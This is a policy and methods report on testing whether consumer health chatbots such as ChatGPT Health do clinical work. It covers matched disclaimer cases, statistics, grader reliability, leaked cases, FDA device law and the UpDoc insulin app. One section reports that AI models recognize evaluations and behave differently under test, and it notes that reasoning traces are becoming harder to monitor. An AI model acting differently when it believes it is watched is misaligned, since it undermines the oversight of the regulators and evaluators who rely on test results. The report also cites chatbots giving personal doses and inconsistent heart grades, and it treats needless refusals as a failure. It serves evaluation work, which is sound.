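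For a narrow product, experts can write such rules directly. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical triage chatbots with simulated users, had local experts define a separate scope for each of three chatbots. A hearing-health chatbot for a program based in South Africa had to handle questions about ears, politely refuse questions about skin or noses, and give no diagnosis, treatment or medication recommendations. The chatbot for a program in Kenya covered diabetes and lifestyle coaching, so advice about diet and blood sugar could pass there but fail in the South African program. A general assistant has no such boundary between topics, so the rules have to come from the company's statements about what the assistant does not do.

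Starting from a statute is riskier. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025), a test for caregiving chatbots, turns the Illinois therapy law into automatic failures for diagnosis, treatment planning and dosing advice. Its examples of forbidden answers include "you should try therapy." But the law bans offering therapy without a licensed professional, and a court is unlikely to find that suggesting therapy to an exhausted caregiver violates it. Because a checklist like this can fail answers that the law allows, the evaluator should publish how each rule was derived from the statute and have a lawyer check the reasoning.

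### Step 2: Test the product that people use

The evaluator should open ordinary accounts in the app or on the website, keep the default settings, and test the general chat and any health section separately. The comparison by Pu and colleagues showed that the API is not a safe substitute. FDA's discussion paper, as quoted by RAPS, would also rule out testing only an "isolated subcomponent," so a company could not pass by testing its safety filter alone.

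Each run needs a new conversation with the memory cleared, because the assistant may otherwise use glucose readings from the previous run. Real users do have saved memories and connected records, though, so a smaller set of test accounts should include an invented medical history. The evaluator should also save screenshots, because a notice beside the text box is part of the declared role but does not appear in the answer's text.

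Large comparisons usually lack some of this realism. Flathers and colleagues sent each question to their 41 models as a single message with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model). This tests every model under the same conditions, but the apps people use on their phones aren't set up this way.

### Step 3: Write matched cases

*Matched cases* are versions of one clinical situation that differ in a single respect, which lets the evaluator attribute a change in the answers to that difference. Here is how the insulin case could vary:

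| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | An instruction to open with the company's statement that the assistant is not a clinician | No such instruction |
| User | "I take 22 units" | "My patient takes 22 units" |
| Urgency | The dose is due tonight | The question is for an appointment next week |
| Turns | All the facts in one message | The same facts spread over ten messages |

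Every combination of these gives 16 versions of each case. With 200 cases and five runs of each version, the evaluator would have 16,000 answers to score. A smaller design would test the disclaimer on all 200 cases and the rest on fewer cases.

A cooperative company could vary the disclaimer by switching it on and off in the assistant's standing instructions. An outside evaluator can paste the company's published wording into the product's custom instructions, if it has that setting. This is a little artificial, since few patients would do it, but it shows whether the declared role restrains the assistant when it is included in the instructions.

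The evaluator should then compare the two versions as assigned, even if the assistant sometimes omits the disclaimer or adds one without being asked. Sorting answers by whether they contain a disclaimer would bring back the problem that matched cases are meant to solve. If the assistant tends to add disclaimers to its riskiest answers, disclaimers would appear to make answers more directive.

To compare how the assistant answers patients and clinicians, the evaluator should use the same wording, spelling and medical facts in both messages, so that writing style can't explain a difference between the answers. Real patients and clinicians write differently, so the evaluator could add a subset of realistic messages to see whether the result holds.

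Unlike adding a disclaimer, making a case more urgent can change the medically right answer. A dose due tonight may call for a firmer answer than a question about next week, so more directive answers in urgent cases are not a sign of a fault. They still matter under FDA's review criterion, because a clinician has less time to check the advice.

The evaluation includes long versions because models can drift from a role as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the model pays less attention to the original instructions as the text grows. Drift also varies by subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three openly available models and found that they drifted from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about therapy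 and philosophy, but stayed stable in conversations about coding. A company's tests on long coding sessions may therefore not predict how its model behaves in long conversations about health.

Madad describes "regulatory boundary creep," in which a model chatting with a caregiver starts with general education, uses phrases like "this sounds like depression" around the tenth turn, and suggests drugs by the fifteenth. The benchmark has only 68 evaluations, one for each of four models in each of 17 scenarios, so it can't distinguish a model's usual behavior from chance variation in a single conversation.

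Forgetting may not be the main cause of drift. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) gave seven models fixed rules for developing research proposals and asked them to restate the rules after each of the first five turns. The models could often restate a rule they were breaking. An evaluator can use the same check by asking the assistant, after its final answer, whether it sets insulin doses. If it answers "no" just after giving a dose of 24 units, it still remembers its declared role, so reminding it more often is unlikely to help.

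Long conversations are also harder to match, because the assistant's replies differ from run to run and a fixed script may stop making sense. Testers need a few prepared alternatives for each message, and the evaluator should publish them.

Some cases should call for little or no direction. Flathers and colleagues included a person grieving three weeks after a spouse's death and a person under ordinary stress. They also asked whether there were "any medications you would recommend," so that the models could answer "no." Asking "What medications would you recommend?" would have pushed the models toward naming one.

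### Step 4: Repeat each run

An assistant may name a dose in one run and refuse in the next, so one run per version is not enough. With five runs, the evaluator can distinguish an assistant that always names a dose from one that does so occasionally. A user can also ask again after a refusal. If an assistant had a one-in-five chance of giving a dose each time, independent of earlier attempts, a person who asked five times would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one.

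The evaluator should run the two disclaimer versions of a case in random order, within about an hour of each other, so that a model update during the study affects both versions about equally.

### Step 5: Remove the disclaimers, then score

Someone other than the graders should delete every statement that the assistant is not a clinician or that its answer is not medical advice. Advice to see a doctor stays in, because it is part of what the assistant recommends. Clinicians then grade the remaining text without knowing which version it came from.

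Other test designs reward the framing that this step removes. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants, tells its graders that guidance on a patient's medication should be "educational context" to discuss with a provider, not a concrete directive. That is a reasonable aim when building a product, but using it to evaluate what the product does could give the same 24 units a better score when the wording is softer.

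The graders answer five questions about each answer as a whole:

| Item | Question | Legal test it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Does the answer rely on facts about this patient? | FDA's focus on patient-specific recommendations |
| Diagnosis | Does it name a condition or a cause? | Diagnosis as a device purpose and as a licensed activity |
| Dose or action | Does it specify what to do, how much or when? | The limit on wellness products that guide clinical action |
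| Options | Does it give one course or several? | The recommendation criterion |
| Basis | Could a professional check the facts and sources behind it? | The review criterion |

For the headline figures, an answer counts as *directive* if it relies on this patient's facts and specifies a dose or action. Someone could reasonably also count every answer that names a diagnosis as directive, so the evaluator should publish the counts for all five items and let others recalculate. The evaluator should use a separate sheet to record whether the dose was correct.

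"Go to the emergency room now" is directive under this definition. The evaluator should report emergencies separately, because an assistant that never directed anyone to emergency care would be dangerous.

An assistant could also score zero by refusing everything, so graders must count needless refusals. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of medical answers, scores deflection and the density of disclaimers on separate scales, which distinguishes an answer with three warnings from one with no medical content. The test set should include questions covered in any leaflet, such as how long-acting insulin works. Refusing to answer them is a failure even under the strictest reading of the company's disclaimer.

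### Two measures

The comparison of role and behavior comes down to two numbers:

- *Directive share under a disclaimer* = directive answers with a disclaimer ÷ all answers with a disclaimer
- *Disclaimer effect* = directive share without the disclaimer − directive share with it

Suppose 200 cases with five runs each give 1,000 answers per version, and every answer in the disclaimer version includes the statement. Graders mark 620 answers as directive with the disclaimer and 650 without it. The directive share under a disclaimer is 62%, and the disclaimer effect is 3 percentage points.

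The rate at which an assistant directs care and the disclaimer's effect on that rate are hard to interpret separately. If an assistant directed care in 5% of answers with or without a disclaimer, the disclaimer's effect would be zero, but only because there was little for it to prevent. Here the assistant directs care in most of its answers, and the statement that it isn't a clinician barely changes that.

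### How precise is the difference?

A thousand answers sounds like a lot, but five runs of one case tend to resemble each other. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a within-case correlation, which is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. If it is 0.5, the effective sample per version is

1,000 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 1,000 / 3, or about 333.

The standard error of the difference, treating the two versions as independent groups, is then

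√(0.62 × 0.38 / 333 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 333), or about 3.7 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly −4 to +10 points. The disclaimer might increase the share of directive answers by about 4 points, reduce it by about 10, or have an effect anywhere in between. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would wrongly narrow the interval to −1 to +7.

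Running each case 20 times would quadruple the cost but raise the effective sample only from 333 to 381. Running 800 cases five times would cost the same and raise it to about 1,333.

But this calculation ignores the best feature of the design, which is that both versions use the same cases. The assistant might always send a person with crushing chest pain to the hospital and never give instructions to someone curious about vitamin D. This difference between cases widens the interval above, although it has nothing to do with disclaimers.

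In a paired analysis, the evaluator takes the share of directive answers without the disclaimer for each case, subtracts the share with it, and averages the 200 differences. The difference is zero for both the chest pain case and the vitamin case. If the two shares have a correlation of 0.75 across cases, the standard error falls by half to about 1.9 points, and the interval narrows to roughly −1 to +7. This interval is about as narrow as the mistaken one, but its precision comes from matching rather than from counting repeats as new evidence.

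The paired interval still includes zero, but this does not prove that the disclaimer has no effect. It is more useful for a regulator to know whether the effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose the evaluator announced in advance that a disclaimer would have to cut directive answers by at least 10 points to count as a real limit. The paired result rules out a reduction that large, because the upper end of its interval is about 7 points. The unpaired result narrowly fails to rule it out.

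### Will graders agree?

At least two clinicians should score each answer in the human-graded sample, and the evaluator should publish how often they agree. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the graders are, because some of it happens by chance. If two people each marked 63.5% of answers as directive at random, they would still agree about 54% of the time, so 80% agreement would be only about 26 percentage points above chance.

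Random grading errors also shrink the difference between versions. If a grader correctly marks 90% of directive answers and 90% of the others, a true disclaimer effect of 10 points would appear as 8. These errors therefore make disclaimers look less useful than they are, which is unfair to the company. Letting graders see the disclaimers could cause a worse error, because they might grade answers with disclaimers more leniently.

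There are too many answers for clinicians to read all 16,000, so an AI model will probably grade most of them. According to Innolitics, FDA's discussion paper would expect graders, including AI graders, to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Under that principle, an OpenAI model should not grade ChatGPT. Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, suggests having people annotate about 1,000 of 10,000 reports and using those to prepare an AI grader for the rest.

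The choice of AI grader can change an evaluation's main result. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, four of seven models correctly restated the rule in more than half of the cases where they broke it, according to one AI grader. According to another, six of seven did. GPT-5.4 consistently graded adherence more harshly than Claude Opus 4.6, but both found a similar effect when the user applied pressure. A grader's harshness shifts the scores in both versions, so much of it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The disclaimer effect should therefore change less than the 62% figure when the grader changes.

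Rare behavior is also hard to evaluate because there may be no examples on which to test the grader. *TherapyGym* (2026) checked its AI grader against experts on 116 dialogues, but the therapy chatbots had not given medical advice in any of them. The researchers therefore inserted one sentence of medical advice into each of 30 dialogues, some with drug names and doses. They concluded that the grader reliably detected the advice, and it raised no false alarms on the unmodified dialogues. Inserted sentences are probably easier to detect than an assistant's "yes, that fits" after a user proposes a dose, so an evaluator should test the grader on replies like that too.

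An evaluator who has measured the grader's errors can correct for them with the same formula that corrects a usage classifier. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries while pursuing a goal, does this and includes the uncertainty from its grader audit in the final intervals. It also resamples whole tasks instead of single runs, because runs of the same task resemble each other.

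### Leaked cases and silent updates

Once an evaluator publishes test cases, developers may train on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web. The assistant could then learn to withhold a dose in the published insulin case and still give one to a patient who words the question differently. Flathers and colleagues plan to release all their cases, which will let others check and repeat the work but make the cases less reliable for testing future models.

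A regulator could keep its current cases secret and publish them after each round so that the company can inspect the evidence then. The evaluator should also run some old cases alongside the new ones. If an assistant directs care in 20% of its answers to published cases but 60% of its answers to new cases of the same kind, leakage is a likely explanation.

Silent updates are harder to avoid. Only 5 of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested offered a dated version that would stay fixed, so the researchers recorded the model name returned with each answer. An app may reveal even less about its model. One remedy is to rerun a small fixed test every night and look for a sudden change, as Innolitics proposed to FDA in 2024 for medical devices.

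Medical researchers have struggled to keep up with new models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications. In early 2023, the newest model named in a study had been out for an average of about four months when the study was published. By mid-2026, the average was 18 months. About two-thirds of the publications that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, but only half of the randomized trials did.

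A regulator can't assume that a newer, more capable model will keep to its role. In ScopeBench, the eight models stayed within their boundaries in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and the most capable ones varied widely. Old evaluation results keep some legal value as evidence of what the company offered at the time, but they become weak evidence about the current product once the model changes.

### When the assistant recognizes the test

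An assistant may behave differently when it recognizes a test than when it is talking to a patient. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts were evaluations. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The main clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions. None of the tests was medical, but a typical clinical case, which lists the patient's age, history and lab values in order, closely resembles an exam question.

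Telling the assistant that the patient is real is unlikely to help. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that the style of a prompt could override an explicit statement that the model was in real use. The cases have to read like messages from patients, with some relevant facts left out and some irrelevant ones included.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's answers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behavior that stays the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. cheema criticizes Anthropic for reporting much more about its model's awareness than about the effect of that awareness.

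Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied the effect in six models working as agents at OpenAI. All six did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

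An assistant could make two such guesses about the insulin question. If it thinks the examiner is checking its boundaries, it may withhold a dose it would give a patient, but if it thinks the examiner is checking its medical knowledge, it may calculate a dose it would otherwise withhold. The evaluator can't know in advance which error to expect, so the cases should give no hint of their purpose. Mixing them with ordinary requests about letters and recipes would help.

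*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable when a test involves a high-stakes task that models don't normally get. Medical tests have an advantage here because people ask assistants about insulin every day, so a well-written case need not stand out.

Evaluators often look for test awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. That reasoning may become a less dependable source. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

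The best check is to compare the written cases with real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. The resulting conversations looked like tests about as often as those in real use. An evaluator could do the same with conversations where people asked about their own treatment, score the new replies on the same five items, and compare the scores with those for written cases of the same kind.

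A simpler check is to count how often a model mentions being in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that rate in its safety evaluations with the rate in real traffic and finds them similar, except in tests where the user tries to break the model's rules. Similar rates are reassuring, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Outside evaluators can't use a company's private logs, but Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. That error is small enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but far too large to detect a 3-point disclaimer effect. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation. The private sample left out chats with attached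 files, which in medicine would exclude many people asking about lab reports.

If the assistant gave a dose in 62% of written cases and 30% of real conversations, the regulator should use the 30% figure to describe what patients get. The written cases would still be better evidence of the disclaimer's effect, because only they can include the same patient asking the same question with and without it.

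## Applying the tests to a consumer health chatbot

OpenAI has published enough about ChatGPT Health, the health section it added to its chatbot on January 7, 2026, for an outsider to try these tests on it. OpenAI's pages describe the product's purpose, how the company trained the underlying models and how many people use them. They contain evidence both for and against the conclusion that the product does clinical work.

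### What OpenAI offers and disclaims

At launch, people could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that the chatbot's answers took their test results, sleep and exercise into account. Some of the other apps, such as the hiking app AllTrails, had little to do with medicine. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggests asking "How's my cholesterol trending?" and offers help with understanding test results, preparing for appointments and comparing insurance. The same page contains the disclaimer that Health is not for diagnosis or treatment.

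At first, OpenAI offered the chatbot only to a small group from a waiting list, and to nobody in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. A regulator shouldn't infer much from that exclusion. Fear of device rules would be an odd reason for it, because a maker's disclaimer generally counts for more under European device law than under US law. OpenAI may have been concerned about privacy law instead.

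In July, OpenAI began opening Health to all logged-in US adults, including those on the free plan. It also removed much of the separation between Health and the rest of ChatGPT. In January, connected records had stayed inside the Health section. OpenAI then found that people with access were having more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, so it now lets the assistant use connected records in any chat, with the user's permission. One of OpenAI's examples is planning a family weekend around a recent injury.

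The July announcement says that ChatGPT can make mistakes, does not replace professionals' care and judgment, and supports people in discussing medical decisions with their provider. It doesn't repeat the January sentence about diagnosis and treatment. That sentence could still appear in the terms or on a screen, so an evaluator should look there before concluding that OpenAI dropped it. But "does not replace your doctor" is a much weaker limit than "not for diagnosis," because a product that doesn't replace a doctor can still be a medical device, as a home blood pressure monitor is.

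FDA has not given a clear answer on ChatGPT Health's status. Its August discussion paper changed no policy, so that status stayed the same. In November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described a policy on generative AI devices as something the agency planned to develop.

### The evidence file

Under US law, any relevant evidence of the maker's intent can help establish a product's intended use. The table sorts the main public evidence about ChatGPT Health into four categories. "Toward" marks evidence that supports a finding that OpenAI intends a medical use, such as diagnosis or treatment. An interest in health is not enough for that finding.

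| Head | Evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | January disclaimer of diagnosis and treatment | Away |
| Claims | "Supporting, not replacing" professional care | Either way |
| Claims | The name "Health" | Either way |
| Claims | Offer to help people understand their own lab results | Toward |
| Claims | Advertised skill at recognizing when someone may need urgent care | Toward |
| Design | Connection to medical records | Either way |
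| Design | Connections to hiking, grocery and workout apps | Away |
| Design | Dedicated health training, with HealthBench to measure the results | Toward |
| Circumstances | A Health screen that asks how the user is feeling and offers to explain lab results | Toward |
| Circumstances | Open to any US adult, with no clinician involved | Either way |
| Known use | More than 300 million people a week with health questions | Either way |
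| Known use | Automated monitoring of health answers for factual errors | Either way |

HealthBench is the hardest item to classify. This OpenAI benchmark consists of realistic health conversations and scoring rules written by physicians. The rules cover safety, clarity and whether an answer tells people to seek care when they should. A company that only wanted to prevent harm would also need a test like this, so the benchmark alone doesn't show whether OpenAI intends the chatbot for clinical use.

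OpenAI's account of how it uses the physicians' work is the deciding evidence. The company describes their approach as "built directly into the model that powers Health," and in July it wrote of "dedicated training" for health conversations. In June, it also reported a study in which physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel compared their answers with the models', across 3,500 reviewed responses, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians. Publishers don't usually test a medical encyclopedia by whether it answers patients better than their doctors do, although OpenAI could say that a doctor is simply the best available benchmark for health information.

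Anthropic's Claude can perform the same function, though there is less of this evidence for it. Claude also imports fitness data, but Anthropic told a newspaper columnist that there is no separate health-tuned version.

OpenAI tracks possible factual errors in health answers across what it describes as billions of messages a week, and it reported that the share of answers with a flagged error fell by 71% in two months. This monitoring makes it harder to argue that counting how often ChatGPT sets an insulin dose would be impractical, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has done so.

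The widely repeated figure of about 40 million daily users should not be used as evidence of how many people use ChatGPT Health. The Mount Sinai press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) states that ChatGPT Health reached that number within weeks of its release. The product was then open only to people from a waiting list, so the figure almost certainly counts people asking health questions anywhere in ChatGPT.

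The evidence is stronger on interpreting lab results than on dosing. OpenAI openly offers to help people understand their own results, which goes beyond the exclusion for software that only displays medical data. None of these OpenAI pages offers to set a dose. A case about insulin dosing would therefore have to start from the assistant's answers and then show that OpenAI knew about them and did not change them.

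The July change also makes usage harder to count. The named health section was the most natural unit for measuring whether use was nearly exclusively medical. But most health chats took place outside that section even before OpenAI made users' records available in other conversations.

### Does it recognize an emergency?

The best-known independent test of the product is the study announced in Mount Sinai's press release. Ramaswamy and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each. The team ran every scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 interactions. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

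In one study, ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke. But it under-triaged 52% of the cases that physicians considered emergencies and correctly identified only 35% of the non-urgent ones, according to Pulse Today. Its suicide-crisis alerts appeared more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it keeps updating the model.

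That reply has some merit. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traced the 52% to four of the 60 scenarios, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. Each scenario had 16 versions, which produced 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 recommended too low a level of care, and 28 of those 33 came from the asthma cases. A physician who reviewed some of the replication's answers did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

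The original prompts also resembled an exam. They required one of four letters, from A (stay home) to D (emergency department now), and told the chatbot to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of each scenario through six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the format each time. On the four emergency scenarios, the results were:

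| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original exam format | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 20.8% |

Every one of the "misses" behind the 50% was advice to be seen the same day, which the graders mapped to C (within 24 to 48 hours), so the result only appears to replicate the original finding. For ketoacidosis without lab results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if they were high or couldn't be checked. Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and a single-message test can't score the rest of that conversation.

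The replication shows that the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often real users with emergencies get bad advice, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers used the API because the product wasn't available in their region. Each format also produced new answers, so the replication can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring.

This argument has little bearing, though, on what the product does, because both sides were measuring how well software triages. An answer that names probable ketoacidosis and tells this patient which reading should send them to hospital does a triage nurse's job, whether a grader marks it C or D. The original study is weaker evidence that ChatGPT Health triages *by default*, since the prompt required it to choose a level. The free-text answers are better evidence of default behavior because they answered ordinary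 questions about whether and how soon to be seen, but they came from models outside the product.

A smaller test used one real person's data. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), reprinted from the Washington Post, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health access to his records of 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, but his doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was very low.

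Adding the columnist's medical records raised the grade to a D. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, and the chatbot sometimes failed to retain his age and sex. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings. Claude's grades ranged only from C to B-minus. One columnist's experience can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the chatbot gave a man a personal assessment of his heart in response to a plain request rather than an exam-style question.

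### The argument that it is already a device

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in their May 2026 piece for the Petrie-Flom Center that FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as a medical device now. They point out that one medical function is enough to justify this, even if another function of the same product only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and that the manufacturer is responsible for complying without waiting for FDA to ask. They also distinguish ChatGPT Health from older websites such as WebMD because ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to records the user has uploaded.

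Their argument from design depends on the untested claim that the product has no guardrails against diagnosing people. Their evidence is that OpenAI's advertising mentions no such safeguards, but a company can build a safeguard without advertising it. Fowler's column provides a little evidence of how the product behaves. ChatGPT declined to estimate the age at which he would die but graded his heart, so it had some limits, though none that stopped it from giving the grade.

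A better version of the argument would start with OpenAI's open invitation, on its own pages, to use Health to understand one's lab results. Given that invitation, a regulator doesn't have to infer from missing guardrails that the company wants people to use Health this way. The regulator would still have to show that this help does more than explain terms and amounts to diagnosis or another medical purpose.

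In *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023), Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues had argued more broadly that chatbots used in patient care fall under device law, and that the chatbots of the time were too unreliable to win approval. The first claim is fairly safe for a product sold for patient care, but it doesn't settle whether a general assistant is such a product. The second is dated because the models are far better now, although a heart grade that swings from F to B would still trouble a reviewer.

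### The reference-tool defense

OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT is a source of information, like a book or a search engine. A home medical guide lists symptoms, suggests causes and gives the usual doses of common drugs. Readers have long used such books to diagnose themselves, and nobody thinks the publisher is selling a medical device. A search engine finds pages that match the symptoms a user types in, whereas an assistant writes the page itself. OpenAI could argue that this difference shouldn't make the assistant a device, because companies would then be penalized for answering a user's specific question.

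This defense has support from a remark by Marty Makary, FDA's commissioner in January 2026. He said on television that FDA would not pursue software that was "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google," as quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables Decision Support Tools*. The remark is not a legal ruling, but a company accused of selling an unauthorized device could cite it as a reason for thinking it had done nothing wrong.

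However, Makary objected to AI that makes "medical or clinical claims" without FDA review, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. He also said in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* that he did not want people changing their medicines because of a screening tool's estimate. He was talking about wearables, but an assistant that changes a user's insulin dose raises the same concern.

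The comparison with a book works best for answers that could go to anyone. An explanation of how long-acting insulin works would suit many readers, and it is hard to see why the law should treat it differently on a screen than in print. But no book could have given Fowler his F, because the grade was specific to him. The defense therefore covers a lot of what ChatGPT Health does, but it weakens as answers rely more on one person's records.

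A second defense is that users shape the output. OpenAI never advertised letter grades for hearts, and Fowler got one because he asked for it. A patient investigator can get a general assistant to produce almost anything, and the result may reflect the investigator's requests more than the company's intent. Although the erratic grades look bad for safety, they are also evidence against intent, because a company that had set out to build a heart-grading function would presumably have made the grades consistent.

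The less the user had to push, the weaker this defense is. Running a plain question repeatedly would help measure how much pushing is needed. The defense is also weaker where OpenAI helped shape the question. Health includes suggested prompts, and when one invites a user to make sense of a lab result, OpenAI can't attribute the topic entirely to the user.

The last defense is that regulation could deprive patients of useful tools. OpenAI quotes a user with several overlapping conditions who turned scattered diagnoses, imaging results and surgery notes into a timeline to share with a physical therapist. The user would lose that ability if a rule led OpenAI to remove the record connection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned FDA that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. OpenAI's comparison with physicians also supports this defense, although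 the company ran it and no patients took part.

Those benefits are real, and people who can't reach a doctor at night would be hurt most by losing them. The benefits should affect how FDA treats a medical function, but not whether the function counts as medical. Insulin pumps, for example, are devices even though they help people enormously.

### UpDoc and a prescribed dose

The same insulin question arises in UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes that has a declared medical role. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) classifies it as a drug dose calculator. FDA received the application on September 29, 2025, and cleared it on December 23.

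FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the insulin-dosing software works. Patients need a prescription. A clinician first chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients then report their glucose readings by voice, text or connected meter, and the software computes the dose from the clinician's settings.

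Suppose a clinician sets UpDoc to add 2 units of insulin after several high morning glucose readings, up to a maximum of 40 units. If a patient taking 22 units reports a week of high readings, UpDoc will instruct them to take 24. A general assistant might give the same number, but UpDoc applies a rule that a clinician chose for this patient beforehand, and the same readings should produce the same dose every time.

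FDA's review of UpDoc shows how much easier it is to assess a narrow function. The company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an existing insulin product, and FDA accepted software documentation and usability studies with patients and clinicians. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable." A general assistant that devises its own plan could not easily take this route, because both products work from a plan that a clinician sets and the assistant therefore has a different intended use.

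Sources disagree about whether UpDoc is the first generative AI device. McGuireWoods reports that the company announced it in June 2026 as the first software device to use large language models with patients, and describes this as the company's own claim. MedTech Dive, however, reported that there were no generative AI devices. FDA's summary doesn't settle the matter because it mentions a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but not a language model or generative AI.

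Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* also looked at a company patent, which describes a language model that handles the conversation and a separate clinical algorithm that sets the dose. On that reading, FDA has cleared UpDoc, a device that contains a language model, but has not cleared a language model to decide insulin doses.

### What could follow from a finding of medical use

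If FDA decided that some function of ChatGPT Health had a medical purpose, the mildest outcome would be *changed claims*. OpenAI could stop advertising ChatGPT's skill with lab results and urgent symptoms, and state its limits more clearly. That would make the declared role more consistent, but ChatGPT would keep giving the same answers, and users who already bring it their lab results would probably continue to do so. FDA closed the WHOOP case only after the company changed both its product and its labeling.

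OpenAI could instead *block a function*, for example by stopping ChatGPT from naming personal insulin doses while letting it explain how doctors adjust them. Evaluators could test whether the block works. Some people with no one else to ask would lose an answer they might have used safely, and others would try a different assistant.

Two private lawsuits seek much broader relief. Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led to a near-fatal blood clot, has asked a court to suspend ChatGPT Health, according to Quartz (2026). A suit over Sam Nelson's fatal overdose also seeks to halt public access to it, according to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*. But both men used GPT-4o, and the events in Winters's case ended before ChatGPT Health existed. Suspending it would disconnect people's records, while ordinary ChatGPT could still answer the kinds of questions at issue in these suits.

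*Clearance of one function* would be more precise. ChatGPT could pass a dosing question to a separate module that works like UpDoc, and FDA could review that module without regulating the rest of the assistant as a device. Updates would be the main difficulty. FDA agreed in advance to several kinds of change to UpDoc, including new languages and new insulin products, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. OpenAI could promise that for a separate module but would struggle to promise it for a general model that calculates the dose itself.

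Finally, FDA could use *enforcement discretion*. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) describes the January guidance as moving in this direction for some professional software. A similar policy for consumers might cover an explanation of a routine cholesterol result, perhaps only if the company publishes the chatbot's test results. The policy would be much harder to justify for advice on how much insulin to take tonight.
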